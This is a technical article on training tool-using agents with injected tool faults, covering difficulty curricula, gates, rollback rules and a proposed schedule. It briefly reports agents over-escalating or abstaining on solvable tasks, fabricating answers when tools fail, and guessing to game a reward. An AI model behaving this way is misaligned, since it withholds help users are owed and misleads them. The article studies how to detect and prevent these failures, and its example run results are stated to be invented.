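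Difficulty ranges from about 1 to 100. Higher levels have more tools to choose from, longer conversations, vaguer instructions, less knowledgeable customers and stricter grading. Each attempt earns −1, 0 or 1. The difficulty rises by three if a batch averages above 0.5 and falls by three if it averages below zero. The table shows the agent's score on a separate test of conversations that require several rounds of tool use.

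| Training | Score |
|---|---:|
| None | 39.88% |
| Difficulty adjusted in steps of three | 46.38% |
| Smaller steps | 43.62% |
| Larger steps | 38.75% |
| Maximum difficulty throughout | 41.50% |

The agent that started at maximum difficulty scored about five points lower than the one on the normal schedule, losing three-quarters of the benefit of training. With larger steps, the agent ended up slightly worse than if it had never trained. The agent on the normal schedule also spent much of its training on the hardest tasks, since difficulty reached its maximum about halfway through, but unlike the agent that started there, it had an easier first half.

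The five-point difference is only somewhat more convincing than NoisyAgent's 1.5 points. The scores are consistent with a test set of 800 tasks, which would give the difference a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so it is barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Another result makes this one harder to trust. When Tang and colleagues fixed only the number of tools at its maximum and let everything else rise gradually, the score dropped to 27.38%. That is far below the score with everything fixed at its maximum, even though the training should have been easier. The parts of the schedule may interact unexpectedly, or training runs may vary a lot. Repeated runs would help show which.

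*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also adjusted difficulty to the agent, by rewarding a task-writing model for producing tasks that the agent solves about half the time. The paper shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The signal is strongest at a 50% success rate and only 36% as strong at 10%. The *GenEnv* agent scored 12.3% higher than one trained on new tasks whose difficulty was not adjusted to the agent.

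This is evidence for matching difficulty to ability. A schedule based on the success gap does this only indirectly, since a small gap can also mean that the agent does badly with or without faults. Guo and colleagues set a target for the success rate itself. Over training, the rate rose from 13.8% and then mostly stayed between 40% and 60%, while the tasks became more complex.

Neither study varied how often tools fail. A more skilled agent can handle a vague customer, but some tool failures leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Developers can reasonably start with easy cases, but a schedule designed for conversation length may not suit tool failures.

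### Where to stop raising the level

A schedule also needs an end point. Chaos engineers inject the kinds of faults that really happen, and a training developer can do the same by counting real faults. Dong and colleagues ran agents on nine public benchmarks and recorded 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510 (13.8%) were errors.

| Type of error | Share of errors | What the agent should do |
|---|---:|---|
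| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry, then switch to another server |
| No permission | 17.9% | Renew its credentials or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether the action took effect, then retry |
| Item not found | 10.5% | Check the identifier or search for the item |
| Invalid request | 10.2% | Correct the request |
| General failure | 8.3% | Read the error before choosing a response |
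| Too many requests | 4.5% | Slow down |
| Connection failure | 0.3% | Retry |

Repeating the call is the wrong response in 47% of these cases, so an injector that produces only brief outages would leave out much of what agents encounter.

The 13.8% error rate probably overstates how often tools break. Invalid requests and missing items make up a fifth of the errors, and many of those are probably the agent's own mistakes. Without these two categories, the rate is about 11%. The figures also come from benchmarks, so a company's logs from its own tools would be a better guide.

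Even the lower rate, 11%, would matter in a long task. If calls fail independently, an attempt with nine calls has a 65% chance of at least one error. At 30%, the chance is 96%. A developer who raises the rate to 30% should have evidence that doing so improves the agent's performance at the rate it will actually face.

An average failure rate is an incomplete target, because a tool that fails on one call in ten all day has the same rate as a tool that is down for a tenth of the day. The end point should therefore specify how long faults last as well as how often they occur.

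Dong and colleagues replaced 20% of tool returns in their training environments with errors, drawing the eight types equally often rather than in their observed proportions. This raised connection failures from 0.3% of the errors to 12.5%, about a 40-fold increase. Equal sampling makes sense for training, because the agent needs enough examples of a rare fault to learn from. The natural mix is better for a final test, since a developer wants to know how often the agent will fail in use.

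In the reinforcement-learning stage, Dong and colleagues perturbed two of every eight rollouts from start to finish. They tried other shares and found only minor differences, though they don't list the values. Without training on the benchmark's own tasks, their agent scored 29.1% on the same noisy benchmark where NoisyAgent's published score is 25.9%.

So a good result doesn't require a rising schedule. But the comparison can't show that a constant level is better, because Dong and colleagues' training differed in many other ways. Before reinforcement learning, their agent imitated 54,000 successful attempts, including recoveries from errors. It therefore began the noisy stage with practice that NoisyAgent's model had to gain as the noise increased.

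They also calculated advantages over all eight rollouts together. With only two perturbed rollouts per task, NoisyAgent's separate calculation would have few differences to use. Even at a 50% success rate, the two would have different outcomes only half the time. A developer who wants to keep the perturbed share low and still compare perturbed rollouts with one another needs more rollouts per task.

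Dong and colleagues collected only tool returns that looked like errors, so their 24,510 cases leave out believable wrong answers. Agents find these faults hardest to notice, and a developer can't set a realistic level for them from error logs. The developer would have to compare a sample of apparently normal results with the correct answers and count the wrong ones.

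## When to stop or step back in training

NoisyAgent's schedule adds faults when the success gap falls below 5 points, but it has no rule for removing them if the agent gets worse. *Bench2Robust*, which Chaoran Chen and colleagues at Amazon published in August 2026, has a separate gate for each phase of training and a rule for ending the last phase early. It also sorts tasks by what the agent needs to do about a fault.

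### Retry, switch or stop

Random faults can reward luck instead of recovery. Chaoran Chen's team removes some of this luck by deciding before each attempt which response the task will require:

- In a retry task, every tool still works some of the time, so repeating a failed call can succeed.
- In a switch task, one tool is down for the whole attempt, but another can do the same job. For example, an agent that can't look up a product by its ID can search for it by name.
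- In an impossible task, every route to a solution is closed, and the agent should hand the customer over to a human.

In addition, each call to a tool that isn't blocked has a 40% chance of a random fault. Six of the nine kinds of fault return an error, and the other three return believable but incorrect data. No tool has more than two random faults in a row, so persisting helps in a retry task. The 40% rate is meant as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail.

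A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 937 customer-service tasks for a shop, with 16 attempts at each task, eight with faults and eight without. During training, its instructions also listed alternative tools, gave the estimated chance of recovering from each kind of error, and told it to hand a customer over only after trying everything else.

### Five phases

| Phase | Retry / switch / impossible | Most random faults per attempt | Condition for moving on |
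|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 2 | Average reward above 0.25 for three iterations |
| 2 | 80 / 20 / 0% | 2 | Agent switches tools in over 25% of cases and passes over 25% of tasks |
| 3 | 60 / 40 / 0% | 5 | Same as phase 2 |
| 4 | 40 / 50 / 10% | 5 | Agent hands over more than 50% of impossible tasks, averages under 15 turns, and gets no worse at retry and switch tasks |
| 5 | 30 / 45 / 25% | 5 | Training stops if the agent keeps handing over too many customers |

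The fault rate stays at 40% throughout, so the limit on faults per attempt controls the intensity. An attempt with ten tool calls has about 1.9 random faults on average with a limit of two, and about 3.8 with a limit of five. Phase 3 therefore breaks the rule of changing one thing at a time, because it doubles both the number of faults and the share of switch tasks.

The early gates look easy to pass. A completed task earns a reward of up to 1, and a failed one can earn up to 0.3 in partial credit. The untrained model completed 64.3% of separate test tasks when the tools worked. If the average reward in phase 1 includes the fault-free attempts, which make up half the total, those successes alone could contribute about 0.32. The agent could then move to phase 2 without recovering from a single fault. The 25% pass rate required in phases 2 and 3 isn't demanding either, because the untrained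 model already passed 43.6% of faulty test tasks when it had the guidance and some extra tools.

The phase 4 gate is better designed. An agent that handed over every customer immediately would easily meet the first two conditions, on impossible tasks and on turns, but it would fail the third because its results on retry and switch tasks would fall sharply. By phase 4, the agent may have lost a skill it demonstrated in phase 1, and a gate that tests only the newest skill would not detect this.

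The final phase guards against the same problem by ending training if the agent persistently hands over customers it could have helped. The published schedule doesn't specify how much over-escalation is too much, how long it must last, or how large a drop counts as a regression in phase 4.

These rules need separate measurements for possible and impossible tasks. In the training run, the overall hand-over rate rose from 23.7% before the agent met any impossible tasks to 33.3% in later phases. If a quarter of tasks are impossible and the agent hands over a third of all tasks, it might be handing over every impossible task and 11% of the others, which would be fairly good, or only half of the impossible tasks and 28% of the others. Chaoran Chen and colleagues treat the overall rate as a diagnostic, not a measure of correct stopping.

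### What the training achieved

The researchers tested the agent on 402 tasks it hadn't trained on, with and without the written guidance. In some tests, they also gave it five extra tools for finding the same information in other ways.

| Version | Working tools | Faults, standard tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with guidance | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
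| Trained, without guidance | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with guidance | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, guidance alone added 16.8 points and training alone added 6.3. Neither noticeably affected performance when the tools were working. When the agent had both guidance and extra tools, training added only 1.9 points, even though phases 2 and 3 concentrate on teaching the agent to switch tools. That gain could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 1.5 points across five repeated tests.

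After each test task, the researchers updated the guidance's estimates based on whether the agent had succeeded. The guidance might lack this advantage in real use, because a shop often won't know straight away whether its agent solved a customer's problem.

The trained skills transferred only slightly to other tasks. Training in the shop added 2.7 points on airline tasks with faults and 1.5 points on a general test of tool calls, both without guidance for the new tasks.

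Training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without it, the agent collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as its repetition rate passed 80%, even though an attempt with four identical calls earned no reward. A likely reason is that once nearly every attempt repeats itself, nearly every reward is zero, and GRPO has almost no successes to learn from.

No version of the agent trained on the final mixture from the start, so the results can't show whether the curriculum's five phases helped. With faults, the full method scored 45.9% and ordinary GRPO scored 23.0%. But the GRPO version had no guidance, and most of the tasks in that comparison came from the training set.

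They also trained each model only once. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. It runs three training methods four times each on Countdown, a number puzzle, changing only the random seed.

| Method | Accuracy in the four runs | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| Ordinary GRPO | 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7%, 7.7% | 26.4% |
| Fixed curriculum | 44.5%, 41.9%, 19.2%, 34.3% | 35.0% |
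| Curriculum that adapts to the model | 45.8%, 58.9%, 25.1%, 39.9% | 42.4% |

A researcher who used only the second seed would conclude that the fixed curriculum was worse than none. The adaptive curriculum beat the fixed one with every seed, by 7.4 points on average. But the standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points, and with only four pairs of runs, the difference would have to be over three times its standard error to pass the usual 5% test, which it isn't. Results may vary more between runs on number puzzles than in a simulated shop, but *Bench2Robust*'s 6.3-point gain comes from one run and needs repeating.

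### The missing reward for stopping

*Bench2Robust* gives the agent no reward for stopping correctly. The benchmark counts an impossible task as a failure whatever the agent does, so an honest hand-over earns partial credit at best.

The way the method calculates advantages may even discourage correct hand-overs, because it pools attempts with and without faults. Suppose six of the eight fault-free attempts at a task succeed, and faults make the other eight impossible to complete. If we ignore partial credit, every failed attempt has an advantage of −0.77, including those in which the agent rightly handed the customer over, so training would make correct hand-overs less likely.

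The written guidance does include instructions on when to stop, and Chaoran Chen's team doesn't claim that the agent learned this from the reward. Their test tasks can all be solved, so the results don't show whether the agent would stop correctly without the guidance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a similar gap between reward and behaviour. A search agent that was rewarded for correct answers got better at guessing instead of searching. The paper concludes that developers have to reward the behaviour they want.

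The Amazon researchers left out a reward for stopping because they feared, reasonably, that the agent would learn to stop too soon. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common scoring rule that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4.5, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%.

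If a model starts by answering almost everything and is wrong too often, it will lose points on average, so training makes it answer less. This can spread to questions it answers well, because the same internal signals influence the decision on every question. Let p be the probability that the model answers. The effect of the reward on that decision is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. The penalty for drifting from the original model weakens by the same factor, so it can't pull the model back. As the model answers less, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a graph.

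Che and colleagues found that, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered from this state.

Changing the size of the penalty may not help under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one attempt in a group of 16 contains an answer and that answer is wrong, its advantage is −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5.

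The proof applies to a simplified model, and the experiments use questions instead of tools. Still, the drift penalty that kept the *Bench2Robust* agent from repeating itself might not stop it from handing off every customer. Developers who reward stopping should therefore measure over-escalation directly.

Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and state how confident it is. Training scores both the answer and the stated confidence, and separate software withholds answers when the confidence is below a chosen level. A tool-using agent could similarly estimate, after each fault, how likely it is to finish the task, and software could use that estimate to decide when to call a human. Developers would still have to test whether the estimates are accurate when tools fail.

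How an agent stops also matters. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with faults ended with the agent confidently making something up. This rose to 38% when the fault returned partial data, but when a tool refused outright, agents tended to fail honestly. In a success rate, an invented answer counts the same as an honest admission of failure, although it is much worse for the customer.

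Training an agent not to give up can lead it to make more incorrect tool calls. In *AgentRobustBench*'s tests of temporary errors, an agent trained without faults failed 808 times. It made no further tool call in 380 of those cases, and nearly all of the other 428 failures were incorrect calls. After training with varied disturbances, total failures fell to 702. The agent gave up in about 240 cases but made about 460 incorrect calls. This is an improvement overall, but incorrect calls to a real booking system could do more damage than giving up.

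### How a success gap can mislead

NoisyAgent's gate uses only the success gap, which is easy to measure but can be small just because the agent rarely succeeds even without faults. An agent that completes 2% of tasks with working tools can lose at most 2 points, so it will pass a 5-point gate even if faults make every attempt fail.

Something similar happened in the tests that Yuxin Chen and colleagues ran for NoisyAgent. Before training, their smaller model completed 1.75% of travel-booking tasks without noise and 0.75% with it. The gap was only one point, but noise eliminated more than half of the successes. In *Bench2Robust*, the 4-billion-parameter model lost just 1.8 points on telecoms tasks under faults because it completed only 21.1% of them with working tools. GLM-4.7 completed 89.5% of the same tasks with working tools and lost 21.1 points, but it still completed 68.4% under faults,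 compared with 19.3% for the smaller model.

A minimum success rate on clean rollouts prevents the most obvious mistakes. If the minimum is 30%, a 5-point drop under faults means the agent loses at most a sixth of its successes.

A gap can also narrow because the agent gets worse. Suppose success falls from 60% to 45% on clean rollouts and from 50% to 42% on perturbed ones. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, so the gate opens even though training is damaging the agent. The no-regression condition in phase 4 of *Bench2Robust* would catch this if it also covered tasks without faults.

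Some perturbed rollouts may not contain a fault. If each call has a 5% chance of failing, 63% of rollouts with nine calls will have no faults. A fault that reduces success by 10 points when it occurs will then produce a gap of only 3.7 points. Developers can avoid this by giving every perturbed rollout a fixed number of faults. Discarding the rollouts without faults would bias the comparison, because longer rollouts are more likely to contain a fault and may also be harder.

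Silent faults need even more care. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) examined 1,191 runs in which tools gave agents false information. In 44 runs, the agent acted on the false information and saw evidence against it at some point, but only 17 of those agents saw the evidence before they first used the information. A gate meant to test whether an agent takes contrary evidence into account should count only runs in which that evidence arrived in time.

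### Small samples and repeated checks

Even a well-designed gap is uncertain. NoisyAgent's training batches contain 32 tasks with, according to the main text, 64 rollouts each, or 2,048 in total. If 10% of the rollouts are perturbed and about 20% of all rollouts succeed, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 205 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,843) ≈ 0.029

This is about 3 points, which is large relative to a 5-point gate. The calculation also treats all rollouts as independent, but rollouts of the same task tend to have similar results. Comparing clean and perturbed rollouts of the same tasks removes some of the variation, but a fault may ruin one task and barely affect another. To account for both, developers can calculate a gap for each task and base the standard error on how much the 32 gaps differ.

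If the true gap is 8 points, the measured gap still has a 15% chance of falling below 5. Developers who check after every batch will probably see this happen eventually, just as repeated checks of a chaos experiment produce false alarms. Requiring several passes in a row reduces this risk. The table assumes a standard error of 2.9 points and independent errors.

| Passes required in a row | Chance that an agent with a true gap of 8 points gets through within ten checks | Average number of checks needed if the true gap is 3 points |
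|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 81% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 18% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3% | 5.5 |

Three passes in a row therefore prevent most mistakes and delay a robust agent by about four checks.

A stricter rule uses a confidence bound to account for measurement uncertainty. Developers add 1.645 standard errors to the measured gap and raise the fault level only if the total is below 5 points. With a standard error of 2.9 points, the measured gap would have to be under about 0.2 points, and an agent with no true gap would fail nearly half the time. The rule becomes practical only with more perturbed rollouts. If half of the 2,048 rollouts are perturbed, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points and the measured gap can be as high as 2.1 points.

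*RLVE* (2025), a method for training language models on problems whose answers a program can check, has a simpler safeguard. It raises the difficulty only after the model has made a minimum number of attempts at the hardest current level, and only if accuracy on those attempts is high enough. Good results on easy problems therefore can't hide poor results on hard ones. Developers could apply the same rule to tool faults by counting only rollouts at the newest fault level.

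### A rule that works in both directions

A gate controls when faults increase, but developers also need a rule for reducing them. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how OpenAI used one when training a robot hand in simulation. Training began with a single value for each property, such as gravity, friction or cube size. The software then gradually widened the range for each property, a method called automatic domain randomization.

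To decide whether to widen a range, the software set one property to the edge of its range and varied the others. After 240 results, it calculated the average number of consecutive successes. It widened the range slightly if the average was at least 20 and narrowed it if the average was 10 or below. An average in between left the range unchanged, which keeps the difficulty from rising and falling with every chance variation. The training method of Tang and colleagues, described earlier, also leaves the difficulty unchanged when the average reward is between its two thresholds.

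OpenAI tested its curriculum separately, which *Bench2Robust* did not do. It compared the gradual method with training at four fixed levels of variation on a simpler task, turning a block. All the agents had the same amount of time, and the gradual method reached good performance much faster than any of the fixed levels. The wider the fixed range, the longer training took. This is useful evidence for gradual widening, but changes in friction are quite different from failed tool calls.

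For tool faults, developers should lower the fault level when the agent rarely succeeds under faults or stops improving. The thresholds could apply to the gap between success rates in clean and perturbed rollouts, with a limit of 15 points, for example, but a wide gap alone isn't enough reason to lower the level. An agent that succeeds in 80% of clean rollouts and 50% of perturbed ones has plenty of successes and failures to learn from.

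### Responding to a breach

When training meets an abort condition, developers can pause the faults, reduce them, restore an earlier copy of the model, or ask a person to investigate.

| Response | When it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pause fault injection | Clean success has fallen, and the cause is unclear | The harmful updates remain in the model |
| Lower the fault level | Too few perturbed rollouts succeed | Damage from some other cause continues |
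| Restore a checkpoint | The agent has collapsed | The same cause can damage the model again |
| Ask a person | A breach recurs or has no obvious cause | Training may have to wait |

Pausing the faults is a good response to a mild decline in clean success because it also helps identify the cause. If clean success recovers, the faults were probably responsible. If it keeps falling, something else may be wrong, such as the learning rate or the reward.

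A pause or a lower fault level is unlikely to help an agent that repeats the same call in almost every attempt, because GRPO has too few successes to reinforce. Developers then need to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the collapse. They should also restore the fault level from that time, or the restored model will immediately face the same faults that led to the collapse.

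*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open language models, describes automatic restoration during pre-training, when a model learns from text before it uses tools. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checks the model's recent loss, a measure of its prediction errors. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once, the system returns to a checkpoint from before the trouble began. Requiring ten high values in a row keeps one bad step from triggering a restart. A more sensitive test only notifies the staff.

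This monitor has no safeguard against returning to the same checkpoint repeatedly. The largest model's training went back more than 250 steps on 40 occasions, counting returns from any cause. One of the smaller models once lost over 22,000 steps. Automatic restoration saves staff from watching a run all night, but it can repeat a failure indefinitely. A limit on repeated restorations would force someone to look for the cause, much as Netflix locks a failed experiment until a person reviews it.

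### A proposed schedule

The following proposed schedule for training a travel-booking agent in a sandbox combines the rules above. Nobody has tested it, and developers would need to adjust the numbers for their own tasks.

Each training batch has 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each. From level 1 onwards, 16 of the 64 are perturbed, so scope stays at 25% while intensity rises:

| Level | What happens in a perturbed rollout |
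|---:|---|
| 0 | No perturbed rollouts |
| 1 | One brief error, which a retry can fix |
| 2 | Three brief errors |
| 3 | One tool is down throughout, but another can do its job |

All 16 perturbed rollouts of a task have the same fault. Half of the tasks use faults from earlier levels so that the agent keeps practising how to handle them. Advantages are computed separately for clean and perturbed rollouts.

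Every 20 updates, the developers pause training and test the agent on 400 tasks it never trains on. They run each task four times with faults from the current level and four times without. These 3,200 rollouts add about 8% to the 40,960 used for training between tests. Retesting an earlier level adds another 4%.

**Gate.** The agent moves from level 0 to level 1 when it completes at least 30% of clean rollouts in two tests in a row. For later moves, it must also meet these conditions in both tests:

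- The success gap plus 1.645 standard errors is below 8 points.
- Success at each earlier level is no more than 5 points below what it was when the agent passed that level.
- The agent hands over no more than 10% of tasks that it could complete.

Perturbed rollouts never exceed 25% of the total, and intensity never exceeds level 3. The developers also check their own logs and remove level 2 if real attempts almost never run into three errors.

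**Abort condition.** Fault injection stops if clean success in a test falls more than 5 points below its value at the last gate, or if the agent hands over more than 20% of solvable tasks in two consecutive tests. Between tests, it also stops if more than half the rollouts in three consecutive batches repeat the same call four times. Small changes between batches don't count, because batches have only 32 tasks each and vary in difficulty.

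If clean success falls or the agent hands over too often, it trains without faults for 20 updates and then retakes the test. If it has recovered, training resumes one level lower, and the agent has to pass that level's gate again. If it hasn't recovered, or if the breach was a collapse into repetition, the developers restore the model and fault level from the last gate. After a second breach at the same level, training stays paused until a person finds the cause.

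The developers use impossible tasks only in a separate test, where they count how often the agent honestly hands the task over, invents an answer or retries pointlessly. They keep these tasks out of training until they can reward stopping without teaching the agent to give up on solvable tasks.

Here is how part of a run might go, with invented results:

| Updates completed | Level | Clean success | Perturbed success | Decision |
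|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 1 | 41% | 37% | First pass |
| 120 | 1 | 43% | 40% | Second pass, so level 2 begins |
| 140 | 2 | 44% | 33% | The gap is too wide, so the agent stays at level 2 |
| 160 | 2 | 36% | 31% | Clean success has fallen 7 points since the last gate, so injection stops |
| 180 | Paused | 42% | Not tested | The agent has recovered and resumes at level 1 |

After 160 updates, the gap was 5 points, with an upper bound of about 7.7 points, so the agent would have passed a test based on the gap alone. If clean success had stayed at 36% after the pause, the developers would have restored the model from update 120 and resumed training at level 1.
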